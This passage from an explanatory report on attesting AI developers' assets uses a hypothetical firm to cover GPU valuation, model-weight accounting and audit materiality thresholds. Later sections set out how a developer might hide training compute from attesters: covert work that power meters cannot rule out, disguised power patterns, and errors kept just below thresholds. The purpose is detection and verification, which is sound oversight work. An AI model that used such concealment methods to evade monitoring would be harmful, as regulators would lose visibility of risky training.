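If Larkmoor defaults, a bank with a lien on its 60,000 running chips can seize them, but it will recover only what somebody then pays for them. Suppose Larkmoor bought the chips two years ago at $30,000 each, or $1.8 billion in total, and wants to borrow $0.9 billion against them. The chips may now be worth less than the loan, even though the loan is only half their purchase price.

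### Five values for one fleet

| Value | What it means | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | What Larkmoor paid | Anyone comparing the company's spending with its promises |
| Book value | The part of the cost that Larkmoor has not yet charged as an expense | Investors reading the accounts |
| Market value | What a buyer would pay if neither side had to hurry | Investors, and lenders deciding how much to lend |
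| Value to the present owner | What the chips will earn or save if Larkmoor keeps them | Shareholders, and managers deciding whether to sell |
| Forced-sale value | What a buyer would pay if Larkmoor or its bank had to sell within weeks | Lenders planning for a default |

An attester can check the cost against invoices and recalculate the book value from Larkmoor's accounting policy. The other three values are estimates, so a report on them should give the date, the assumptions and the estimator's name. An insurer covering the building against fire needs another figure, the price of replacing the lost capacity, possibly with fewer, newer chips.

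Book value and market value can stay far apart for years. American accounting rules let a company keep equipment at book value as long as it expects the equipment to bring in at least that much cash in total, without discounting cash that arrives later. Larkmoor could carry its chips at $1.2 billion even if nobody would pay $0.8 billion for them. If the price of used chips rose above $1.2 billion, the rules would not let Larkmoor raise the book value.

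### How long a chip lasts

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years in which a company expects to use it. Under the straight-line method, every year bears an equal share, so book value depends on a number of years that the company chooses and its auditor tests. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an essay published by a venture-capital firm, reports that the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius use six and four years for the same hardware. Here is what different choices would mean for Larkmoor:

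| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Book value after two years | $0.9 billion loan as a share of book value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years (CoreWeave) | $300 million | $1.2 billion | 75% |
| 5.5 years (Meta) | $327 million | $1.15 billion | 79% |
| 4 years (Nebius) | $450 million | $0.9 billion | 100% |
| 3 years (some critics) | $600 million | $0.6 billion | 150% |

Assuming a longer life for hardware also raises reported profit in the early years. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to net income (Meta's annual report, cited in Feeley 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). That same month, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because it thought AI was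 making hardware go out of date faster.

It helps to check which equipment a policy covers. In October 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. That change applies to the buildings, not the servers inside them.

The best-known critic is Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash. In November 2025 he claimed that the largest cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). Nvidia now releases a new chip design about once a year, and customers may pay much less for an old chip that still works if a new one does the same job with less electricity. On this view, a chip's true useful life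 is two or three years. The argument matters more as spending grows. Weil (2026), in *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, cites a projection that five technology companies will spend $3 trillion on property and equipment over four years, and complains that investors get too little information about future depreciation.

*AI Compute Financings* (2026), from the rating agency KBRA, makes a distinction that an attester could apply to this disagreement. A chip's useful life is how long it works, and its economic life is how long customers will pay an attractive price for it. Burry's critics have mostly answered with evidence about economic life. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that when the contract for a batch of H100s expired, his company immediately re-let them at 95% of the original price. In August 2026 he disclosed a contract running into 2029 for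 A100s, a chip from 2020.

That is good evidence against a three-year life, at least for those chips, but it comes from CoreWeave, which borrows against its hardware. Its finance chief also said that only a very limited share of the fleet was coming up for renewal, so the sample is small. According to Tom's Hardware, one reason A100s have stayed in use so long is the buildings that house them. A system of eight A100s draws 6.5 kilowatts and can go in an older hall built for about 20 kilowatts per rack, whereas Nvidia's current racks need 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. The owner of an old hall can't easily install anything newer, so it is better off keeping A100s that earn a little than leaving the racks empty. Larkmoor's bank would not have that advantage if it had to move the chips elsewhere.

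### What old chips rent and sell for

Rents have moved in both directions. Data Gravity puts the price of renting an H100 at about $8 an hour in early 2024, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Burry made his claim about a month after the October low. By November 2026, customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, were agreeing to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, quoted in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips, and her figure is the largest increase, not the typical one.

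Small changes in rent make a large difference to an owner. Suppose power, space and repairs cost Larkmoor $1 per chip-hour. At a rent of $1.70 a chip is worth 70 cents an hour to it, and at $2.35 it is worth $1.35, so a 38% rise in rent almost doubles the benefit of owning the chip. Larkmoor uses these chips itself, but would otherwise have to rent others. If all 60,000 stay busy, they are worth the following amounts, with no discount for having to wait:

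| Remaining life | Rent of $1.70 an hour | Rent of $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $0.37 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Four years | $1.47 billion | $2.84 billion |

The largest figure is almost eight times the smallest, and each assumption behind it has had respectable supporters within the past two years.

None of these figures is a resale price. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year before, but he was explaining why Meta would keep using its chips. A bank that has seized chips wants to know what another buyer would pay. Data Gravity cites estimates that servers two or three years old fetch 50–70% of the price of new ones if the buyer takes over the whole cluster while it is running. In a distressed sale, where somebody has to remove, retest and split up the machines, they might fetch 30–50%.

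For Larkmoor's fleet that means $0.9–1.26 billion as a running cluster, or $0.54–0.9 billion in a distressed sale of the parts. The distressed sale would just cover the bank's $0.9 billion at the top of that range, before the cost of moving the servers, and would lose the bank $360 million at the bottom.

Even those ranges rest on very few sales. The broadest public record that Data Gravity found covers 10,911 units sold over three years for $26.3 million. The average price was around $2,400, so most of the units were probably much older or cheaper than H100s. Larkmoor's fleet is more than five times as large as everything in the record, and a bank that tried to sell it all in a month might push the price down. The data also excludes private sales, some of which may be large.

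Financial firms have started to build substitutes for a proper market. One company publishes a daily index of H100 rents and calculates chip values from it, and the exchange operator CME planned to open trading in rental futures in October 2026. These tools could protect an owner against falling rents, but they would be less useful to a lender with 7,500 second-hand servers to sell, because a server's price also depends on its condition and the cost of installing it in another building.

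Data Gravity finds it revealing that Nvidia's August guarantee on data centres for OpenAI, worth up to $105 billion, covers the value of buildings and power equipment but not Nvidia's own hardware. Nvidia may doubt that its old chips will sell for much, or it may simply prefer to take them back, which the contract allows. Broadcom has been bolder and given lenders a guarantee on the chips leased to Anthropic.

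### CoreWeave's three loans

Lenders can avoid relying on resale prices by lending against a customer's promise to pay. CoreWeave puts chips and the customer contracts for them into a subsidiary, which borrows money and repays it from the customers' payments. The company took out three such loans in 2026. It disclosed the terms of the first in March (CoreWeave, 2026). The second followed in May (CoreWeave, *Current Report (Form 8-K)*, 2026) and the third in August (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*).

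| | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Rating | A3 (Moody's), A (low) (DBRS) | Ba2 (Moody's), BB+ (Fitch) | Ba2 (Moody's), BB+ (Fitch) |
| Interest above SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Customers | One, with an investment-grade rating | Two large companies without one | A mixed group |
| Length of customer contracts | At least as long as the loan | At least as long as the loan | About three years, against five for the loan |
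| Guarantee from CoreWeave itself | Only for specified "bad acts" | Full | Full |
| Minimum cash cover | 1.15 times | 1.35 times | 1.35 times |
| Final repayment | March 2032 | November 2031 | September 2031 |

SOFR is a benchmark interest rate for overnight dollar loans. The cash cover is the money the subsidiary has available for its debt divided by the payments due, so lenders in March wanted at least $115 available for every $100 due. Moody's A3 is an investment-grade rating, five steps above Ba2, which marks riskier debt.

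All three loans pay for GPU servers, yet the August lenders charged 3.25 percentage points more than the March lenders. On a $900 million loan, that would add about $29 million a year in interest. Friedman argues in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that the gap in rates between March and May mainly reflects the customers' credit risk. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the March loan depends on contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, while CoreWeave says only that the May customers are large and below investment grade.

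The guarantees strengthen Friedman's argument. The May lenders wanted twice the spread even though they can pursue CoreWeave itself if the subsidiary cannot pay, which the March lenders mostly cannot do. Friedman concedes that some of the difference may arise because the banks sold the May loan to a wider group of investors with different demands.

The step from May to August is harder to interpret. The ratings did not change, but the August contracts last three years on average and the loan lasts about five. Repayment in the last two years therefore depends on customers renewing or CoreWeave finding new ones, which in turn depends on what three-year-old chips can earn. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of GPUs, but The Energy Mag reports that the banks first offered the loan at 4.25 to 4.5 points above SOFR and had to raise the interest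 before it sold. Contract length may not explain the whole extra point, because CoreWeave's shares had by then fallen about 52% from their June high, and investors may have become more nervous about the company in general.

Data Gravity searched the August credit agreement for words such as "appraisal", "residual value" and "loan-to-value" and found none. A word search can miss the same idea in different words, and the agreement does define a "GPU Depreciated Amount". But if the search missed nothing, the lenders valued the chips by an accounting schedule and never arranged for anyone to check their resale value. KBRA reached a similar conclusion in July, that comparable hardware can support debts of very different quality, depending on where the repayments will come from.

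Larkmoor's bank is in a weaker position than any of CoreWeave's lenders in one respect. Larkmoor uses the 60,000 chips for its own work, so no outside customer has promised to pay for them, and the bank has to rely on Larkmoor's finances and the chips' resale value. If Larkmoor did rent them out, an attestation for the bank should cover the contract as well as the hardware, including who the customer is, the minimum they must pay, when the contract ends and on what conditions they can cancel.

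### Why a model can have a book value of zero

Larkmoor's newest model may be worth more than all the company's chips and still not appear on its balance sheet. American accounting rules require companies to record research and development as an expense when they do it. The final training run took 75.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $178 million at $2.35 an hour. Larkmoor would report that kind of spending as an expense for the year, not as an asset. The rule is strict because nobody knows during the research whether it will succeed, and a company that could record research as an asset would be tempted to record its failures as assets too.

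Software is a partial exception. If customers use a program over the internet and can't take a copy away, American accountants treat it as internal-use software. Under the older rules, the company records early planning as an expense and the cost of writing and testing the program as an asset. A frontier training run looks more like research because its outcome is so uncertain, though a developer could argue that model weights are internal-use software.

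The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, updated its rules for internal-use software in September 2025. The update removes the project stages, which suited software developed one stage at a time. A company will instead start recording an asset once its managers have approved and funded the project and will probably complete the software and use it as intended. Completion isn't considered probable while significant uncertainty remains, for example because the software has novel or unproven features that the company has not yet got working through coding and testing.

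Companies must apply the update in financial years that begin after 15 December 2027, and may do so earlier. It would probably change little for Larkmoor's next big training run, because the run is meant to produce abilities that are still unproven. A routine project, such as adapting a finished model to answer questions about insurance claims, could more easily qualify as an asset. Two developers might still classify similar projects differently, so an attester comparing them should ask what each has recorded as an asset. If Larkmoor sold copies that customers could run themselves, separate rules would apply, which the update does not change.

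Under international accounting rules, which many companies outside the United States follow, research is always an expense. But a company must record development costs as an asset once it can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible, that it can finish and use or sell the result, and that it can measure the cost reliably. It can't later add costs it has already expensed. A developer in Paris might therefore record a model at part of its cost, where a competitor in California would record it at zero.

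Acquisitions are different because the buyer has paid a price. Suppose an unrelated company buys Larkmoor for $20 billion. The buyer has to divide that sum among the things it got. If its valuers put the model at $3 billion, that amount appears on the buyer's balance sheet, even though Larkmoor carried the same weights at zero the day before. The $3 billion is still an estimate, because the buyer paid for the whole company. Skilled staff don't count as a separate asset, so whatever they add to the price goes into goodwill, the amount left over once the buyer has valued everything it can identify.

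If the buyer purchased only the finished weights, it would record the price it paid. If it purchased an unfinished model alone, American rules would usually require it to expense the price immediately, unless it had some other use for the model. If the same person controlled both the buyer and the seller, the assets would normally keep their old book value, which for weights could be zero. The value of an AI model on a balance sheet therefore reflects how the owner got it more than what it is worth.

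### Pricing one model in three ways

Valuers estimate an asset's worth from its cost, sales of similar assets, or the income it will produce. Each method is hard to apply to Larkmoor's model.

A buyer should not pay more than it would cost to make an equally good model, so the cost method starts with the $178 million for the final run. Research experiments in the same quarter took another 43.2 million chip-hours, or about $100 million, and the developer also paid for salaries and data. How much of this additional spending to count toward the model is debatable, because some experiments failed and others will help with the next model. The figure also goes out of date quickly. If better techniques let a competitor reach the same quality next year with a quarter of the computing, the cost of replacing the final run would fall from $178 million to about $44 million. The cost method also doesn't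 measure the model's quality, because a training run costs the same whether or not the resulting model is useful.

The market method needs comparable sales, and companies rarely if ever sell a frontier model's weights on their own in a public deal. The nearest precedents involve other kinds of intellectual property. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Intellectual Property Collateral and the Governance of Innovation Finance* reports that a group including Apple and Microsoft paid about $4.5 billion for the telecommunications patents of Nortel, a bankrupt equipment maker. But patents are public and the law stops others from using the inventions, whereas weights are valuable mainly because they are secret. Once a copy is on the internet, the buyer no longer has exclusive access, whatever the contract says. A free model of nearly the same quality would also limit the price.

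For the income method, suppose the model earns $100 million this month after the cost of running it, and that its earnings then fall by 10% a month as customers move to newer models. The total over its whole life is:

$100 million + $90 million + $81 million + … = $100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion

If earnings fell by 5% a month, the total would be $2 billion, and at 20% it would be $500 million. Larkmoor's managers have a strong incentive to believe the 5% figure. Kress said in November that the price AI companies charge per token had fallen almost 60% since May, but that use was rising, so a forecast made in the spring could have been too high or too low.

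The model also needs chips, engineers, a sales team and a trusted brand to earn the $100 million. If those account for $70 million of the first month's earnings and the same share of later earnings, the model's own value drops from $1 billion to $300 million. Valuers have accepted methods for making this split, but an attester checking one would mostly be checking someone's judgement.

A lender would be wise to assume even less, because the engineers may leave before the sale. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, a business-school professor and a banker warn that such assets can lose value quickly when a company's operations collapse, and that AI systems depend on the people who manage them even more than older kinds of intellectual property do.

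Somebody may also have stolen the weights already. If a leak would remove 80% of the model's value, and a buyer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a copy is in circulation, the buyer should offer 8% less. On a $1 billion model that is $80 million, far more than a thorough report on Larkmoor's security would cost.

The same file is worth between $44 million and $2 billion, depending on which of the three methods is used. An attester could confirm that Larkmoor followed a published method, used real revenue figures and did the sums correctly, but would find it much harder to support a single value. A lender should ask for the calculation under both the managers' forecast and a pessimistic one.

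### Where money is the wrong measure

Suppose Larkmoor withdrew an older model last year. The model has no customers, its book value is zero, and nobody wants to buy it. But it may still be able to help someone break into computer systems, and a thief could run it on a single server with eight modern chips. Larkmoor's accounts don't include any resulting harm, since most of it would fall on other people.

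A company that protected its assets in proportion to their price would guard this old model least. Larkmoor might move it to cheap storage and stop monitoring who opens the file. Its insurer would also misjudge the risk if it relied on the price, because replacing the model would cost nothing but the claims after a theft could be enormous.

A model can become less dangerous as it ages. A thief gains little by stealing it if freely available models can now do everything it can, and defenders may have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Testing its abilities against those of freely available models is a better guide to the danger than its age or price. The inventory of weights should therefore include retired models and their most recent test results.

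The problem is milder for chips. On a six-year schedule, the book value of Larkmoor's 60,000 chips falls by $300 million a year, even though they keep doing the same number of calculations. The book value reaches zero after six years, and Zuckerberg expects Meta to use its chips for longer than that. Rents can mislead in the other direction, because if the price of computing doubled, the fleet would appear twice as large without any added chips. A regulator who wants to know what Larkmoor could train should ignore the dollar figures, ask for the number of working chips or operations, and set any legal limit in those units too.

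Lenders and investors need dollar figures, because Larkmoor has to pay its debts in dollars and they can't judge from a count of chips whether it can. One report could serve both groups by listing the number of working chips, their cost and their book value in separate columns. The value column may often be blank for weights, and the attester should state that a blank means "not measured" so that nobody concludes the weights aren't worth stealing.

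## How large an error has to be to matter

Suppose Larkmoor claims to have 100,000 working accelerators and the attester counts 99,600. The attester can still conclude that the claim is fairly stated if the error is not material, meaning that no reader would act differently if they knew the true number. The attester has to choose the materiality threshold before starting work, because the sample must be large enough to detect a shortfall of that size.

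### The 5% rule of thumb

Under the Financial Accounting Standards Board's definition, an error is material if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report. For the US Supreme Court, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of information. ISAE 3000 applies the same idea to other kinds of claim, but refers to the report's intended readers instead of investors.

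None of these definitions contains a number, so many auditors start from a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% is probably immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, accepted this as a first step but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They gave the hypothetical example of a company whose errors had overstated its profit by 4%, and whose managers and auditor concluded that anything under 5% could stay in the accounts. The bulletin is staff guidance, not a binding rule. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* reports that experts were still content with it on its 25th anniversary in 2024.

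The staff listed circumstances in which a small error may be material. Several of them have close equivalents at Larkmoor:

| Circumstance | Example at Larkmoor | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| The error hides a breach of a loan's conditions | The bank requires 59,000 working chips as collateral. Larkmoor reports 59,300 and has 58,900 | 0.7% |
| It affects compliance with regulations | Larkmoor reports a training run of 0.98 × 10^25 operations, just under a legal threshold of 10^25. The run took 1.01 × 10^25 | 3% |
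| It masks a change in a trend | Reported safety compute rises from 12.0 to 12.1 million chip-hours. It really fell to 11.9 million | 1.7% |
| It raises managers' pay | Managers get a bonus for reaching 100,000 chips, and there are 99,600 | 0.4% |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | Larkmoor secretly sold 64 chips to a buyer barred by export controls | 0.06% |

The SEC staff also distinguish between errors in things a company can measure precisely and errors in estimates. Larkmoor can count its chips, so it has less excuse for being 400 short than for misestimating utilisation by 0.4%.

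Errors in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel out. If Larkmoor lists 3,000 rented chips as owned, its total is still correct, but the bank believes it could seize 3,000 chips that belong to somebody else. The staff would have an auditor consider each error separately and then all of them together, including small errors that recur year after year. They were writing about financial statements and cautioned that their text (Federal Register, 1999) is not definitive guidance for other contexts, so an attester would be applying it to chips by analogy.

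### When 5% is a whole training run

Larkmoor's chips performed an estimated 3.1 × 10^26 operations in the quarter, based on their peak speed and utilisation. A 5% error would be about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the 10^25 training operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) also uses the EU threshold as one of its two tests for a "frontier" model. An attester who tolerated a 5% error could therefore give Larkmoor a clean opinion even if the company had hidden an entire training run above that threshold.

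The problem gets worse as a company grows. These figures assume H100s running at 40% of their peak speed:

| Chips | Operations in a quarter | 5% of the total | Runs of 10^25 operations that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 16 |

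In the last row, the tolerance would exceed 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a training run under an American executive order that has since been revoked. An investor comparing two companies' capacity can reasonably accept a larger error from the larger company, but a regulator can't, because the other computing a company does doesn't make its model any safer.

An absolute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, avoids this problem, but the number is open to dispute. Better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more capable models through. A run's total also depends on whether repeated calculations count. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer leaves them out and declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Unless the criteria specify which figure to report, an honest developer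 could appear to be hiding 0.5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has for decades used absolute thresholds that are the same for a small laboratory and a giant factory. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For uranium it is 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 kilograms if it is not.

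To check for missing material, a plant's operator adds what arrived to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a measurement of what is there. The difference is called material unaccounted for. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 7,500 and ships 7,400. It should have 600 left. If it measures 590, then 10 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is more than a significant quantity.

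If the plant handles sealed items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and the IAEA expects somebody to investigate any other result. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never get zero, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% at a store for nuclear waste.

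One per cent is a lot of plutonium at a large plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a 1990 calculation for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium. A 1% uncertainty is 75 kilograms. If inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm only when at least 1.645 times that amount, or 123 kilograms, seems to be missing. But if exactly 123 kilograms really were missing, measurement error would push the result below the alarm level half the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, it has to be larger by another 1.645 times the uncertainty:

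2 × 1.645 × 1% × 7,500 kg ≈ 246 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. American engineers had the same problem in the late 1970s. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, the amounts of material flowing through the large Barnwell plant made the IAEA's detection goals hard to meet.

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and critic of the system, also describes discrepancies at working plants. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the plutonium unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. Much of it was dust inside the equipment, and the operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing the equipment to get the figure below 10 kilograms. At Sellafield in Britain, a pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium for some eight months before anyone noticed. The accounting staff were the first to notice the leak, which counts in the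 method's favour.

The 8-kilogram threshold may also be too high. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces an estimate that 1 to 3 kilograms of plutonium would be enough for a small weapon, depending on the builder's skill. The IAEA supplements material accounting with seals, cameras and inspections.

### What carries over to compute

Chips, like nuclear fuel assemblies, have individual serial numbers, so none should be unaccounted for, and the attester should follow up any discrepancy. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that developers could file confidential hardware inventories modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear plants submit. It rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because a central body would need the power to demand the lists. Larkmoor can avoid that obstacle by agreeing to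 give its inventory to an attester.

Operations are more like plutonium solution, because the attester can only estimate them. Applying the Rokkasho formula to Larkmoor, with 10^25 operations as the significant quantity, gives the precision the attester would need:

10^25 ÷ (2 × 1.645 × 3.1 × 10^26) ≈ 1%

An uncertainty of 1% corresponds to about 0.4 percentage points of utilisation. If the attester can measure that well, Larkmoor is much easier to check than Rokkasho, where the same relative error could conceal 30 significant quantities. But for a company with ten times as many chips, the attester would need an uncertainty of 0.1%.

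A power meter is far less precise than this if the developer is trying to hide work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of Nvidia A100s to calculate how much hidden work even a perfect meter could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most work the chips could have done at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a less precise, faster format. Under the most favourable restrictions on the developer, such as having to let the checker re-run the declared work, it fell to 0.059. Larkmoor's chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in a quarter at full speed. If the A100 results held for them, even the best case would leave room for 4.6 × 10^25 hidden operations, more than four times the EU's threshold.

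The pattern of power use may reveal training runs too small to show up in the quarterly total. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers looked for the regular rhythm of training in simulated data-centre power readings. They detected at least 96% of runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%. If the method works as well in real data centres, an attester could use it to look for such small runs.

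The nuclear comparison fails for model weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium, but finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights, which lets people skip the expensive training. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so material accounting can't detect the theft, and one copy is enough to run the model on as many machines as the thief can find.

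### Thresholds for each asset

The following thresholds are starting points for Larkmoor and its readers to argue about, not established standards.

| Error or finding | Material if it reaches | Whom this serves | Who might choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips pledged to the bank that are missing or broken | 600 chips, or enough to breach a loan condition | The bank | An investor, who might accept 5% of the fleet |
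| Chips left off the list | 800 H100 equivalents in total | Regulators and foreign governments | The bank, which is rarely worse off if Larkmoor has extra chips |
| Unexplained compute | 10^25 operations in any 12 months | Regulators and foreign governments | An investor, who might accept 5% |
| Unexplained copies of the weights | One | Regulators and insurers | A buyer of an old model that is no better than free ones |
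| New liens | $5 million in claims ahead of the bank's, or any lien on the weights | The bank | An investor, who might look at total debt |
| A shortfall in safety resources | Any amount that breaks a pledge, or otherwise 5% of the safety figure | The public and regulators | The bank, which may not need the figure at all |

Six hundred chips are 1% of the bank's collateral. At the distressed prices of $9,000 to $15,000 a chip suggested by estimates for used servers, they would sell for $5.4–9 million, or up to 1% of the $0.9 billion loan. A random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of revealing a shortfall that large, so the threshold is also practical to test. The $5 million limit on liens is similar because the bank loses as much from a prior claim of $5 million as from $5 million worth of missing chips. The limit applies to the total because Larkmoor could otherwise grant many liens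 that were each below it. No minimum applies to liens on the weights, because even a small debt could give a creditor the right to take a copy.

The threshold for chips left off the list depends on how much computing they could do. One H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations a year, so 800 of them could complete a run of 10^25 operations in a year. When the attester checked the sales records of Larkmoor's suppliers, it found 800 chips that Larkmoor could not explain. These were only 1% of the chips Larkmoor owned, and a lender might well have ignored them, but they would be material to a regulator.

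The threshold for unexplained compute covers 12 months because a developer could spread a run over several quarters. To stay under it, Larkmoor would have to leave fewer than 6.9 million chip-hours unexplained in a year, or 0.8% of its capacity. It had 10.8 million unexplained chip-hours in a single quarter.

The attester may be unable to measure that precisely. With a 1% uncertainty each quarter, the smallest hidden total that the attester could reliably detect over a year would be about 2 × 10^25 operations if the errors were random, and 4 × 10^25 if they all went in the same direction. The attester should still keep the threshold, because materiality depends on the reader's decision, and poor meters do not make a hidden run less of a concern to a regulator. It should qualify the conclusion and state the smallest hidden run that the work would have caught. Lyman recounts that the IAEA once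 used a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect, and had apparently dropped it by 1991.

The threshold of one copy should apply only to copies outside the approved systems, since every server that loads the model holds a copy. Part of a model can matter too, so the attester should treat an unexplained transfer above RAND's suggested yearly limit, about 2 gigabytes for Larkmoor's compressed model, as seriously as an unexplained copy. The exception for old models should depend on test results, not price.

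An attester should measure errors in the safety figure against that figure, not against Larkmoor's total compute. The company promised about 11.9 million chip-hours for safety in the quarter. Five per cent of its total capacity is 10.8 million, so an attester who used that as the threshold could overlook a shortfall of 91% of the pledge. Even 5% of the safety figure is too loose when the company is close to its target. If Larkmoor provided 11.7 million chip-hours but reported 12.0 million, the error would be under 3%, but the company would appear to have met a pledge it had missed.

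When a report serves readers with different thresholds, the simplest solution is to apply the strictest threshold to each line, but this can be expensive. Detecting a 0.1% shortfall in chips takes a sample ten times as large as detecting a 1% shortfall, so a reader who wants that precision might have to pay for the extra work. Governments may also disagree about how much uncertainty they can tolerate. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider a system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a country's hardware. They conclude that the unseen 20% could be acceptable or not, depending on the agreement's purpose, and add that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable.

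### Hiding just below the threshold

If Larkmoor knows that 10^25 unexplained operations are material, it also knows it might get away with 0.9 × 10^25. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman in the late 1990s, complained that some companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then call them immaterial (quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*). The IAEA likewise lists hiding a diversion within the material unaccounted for as a known method of concealment.

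The attester should publish the threshold, because otherwise readers could not tell what a clean conclusion had ruled out, but keep the sampling plan and the dates of surprise visits secret. The criteria should also state that a deliberate error can be material at any size. The SEC's staff take nearly this position. They regard intent as strong but not conclusive evidence that an error is material, because managers are unlikely to falsify a number that nobody cares about.

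Adding up the residuals over time also helps. CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from an anti-nuclear group, notes that plutonium losses below 8 kilograms a year can exceed that amount over several years, and the IAEA keeps a cumulative total. If Larkmoor hid 0.9 × 10^25 operations every quarter, its 12-month total would pass the threshold in the second quarter. Bank customers similarly split large payments to avoid reporting rules. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says investigators can detect this, and suggests similar audits of organisations suspected of undisclosed compute purchases.

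The attester should also look at the direction of the errors. If they were random, Larkmoor's estimated residual would be too high about as often as too low, and the chance of eight quarters in a row on the same side would be under 1%. An innocent cause can also push every result the same way, as the dust did at Tokai, so a series of positive residuals is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. A developer could still hide one small run, but readers can tell from a published threshold how large that run could be.

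### Too many small findings

If the threshold were so low that the attester had to report every broken chip and mislabelled job, the report would run to hundreds of pages, and a regulator might miss the one entry that mattered. Statistical tests add false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 20 tests a year would wrongly flag an honest developer about once a year. Lowering the rate to 1% would reduce that to once in five years, but the smallest loss the attester could reliably detect would rise by about a fifth. Lyman thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms when the danger is a nuclear weapon, and a regulator worried about dangerous models could make the same case.

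The attester can limit the clutter by using a lower threshold for asking questions than for changing the conclusion. Similarly, the IAEA normally starts by asking the country to clarify an anomaly, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). It can then request more information, repeat the measurements, or ask for access beyond what its inspectors usually get. At Larkmoor, the attester would send an email about a missing chip, and most such questions would end when somebody found the repair record. The attester would list the questions that remained open and total the errors before reaching a conclusion, because small errors could be material together.

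The public report would then contain only the material findings, the thresholds and the number of open questions. Regulators could receive the full list. Larkmoor could also volunteer smaller discrepancies, just as countries, according to Krawec, sometimes report nuclear transactions below the IAEA's compulsory minimum. Each open question needs a deadline, because Lyman found that inspectors and plant operators had left some discrepancies unresolved for years. A developer could use similar delays to keep an 800-chip discrepancy out of the conclusion indefinitely.

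## How often to report, and when a report lapses

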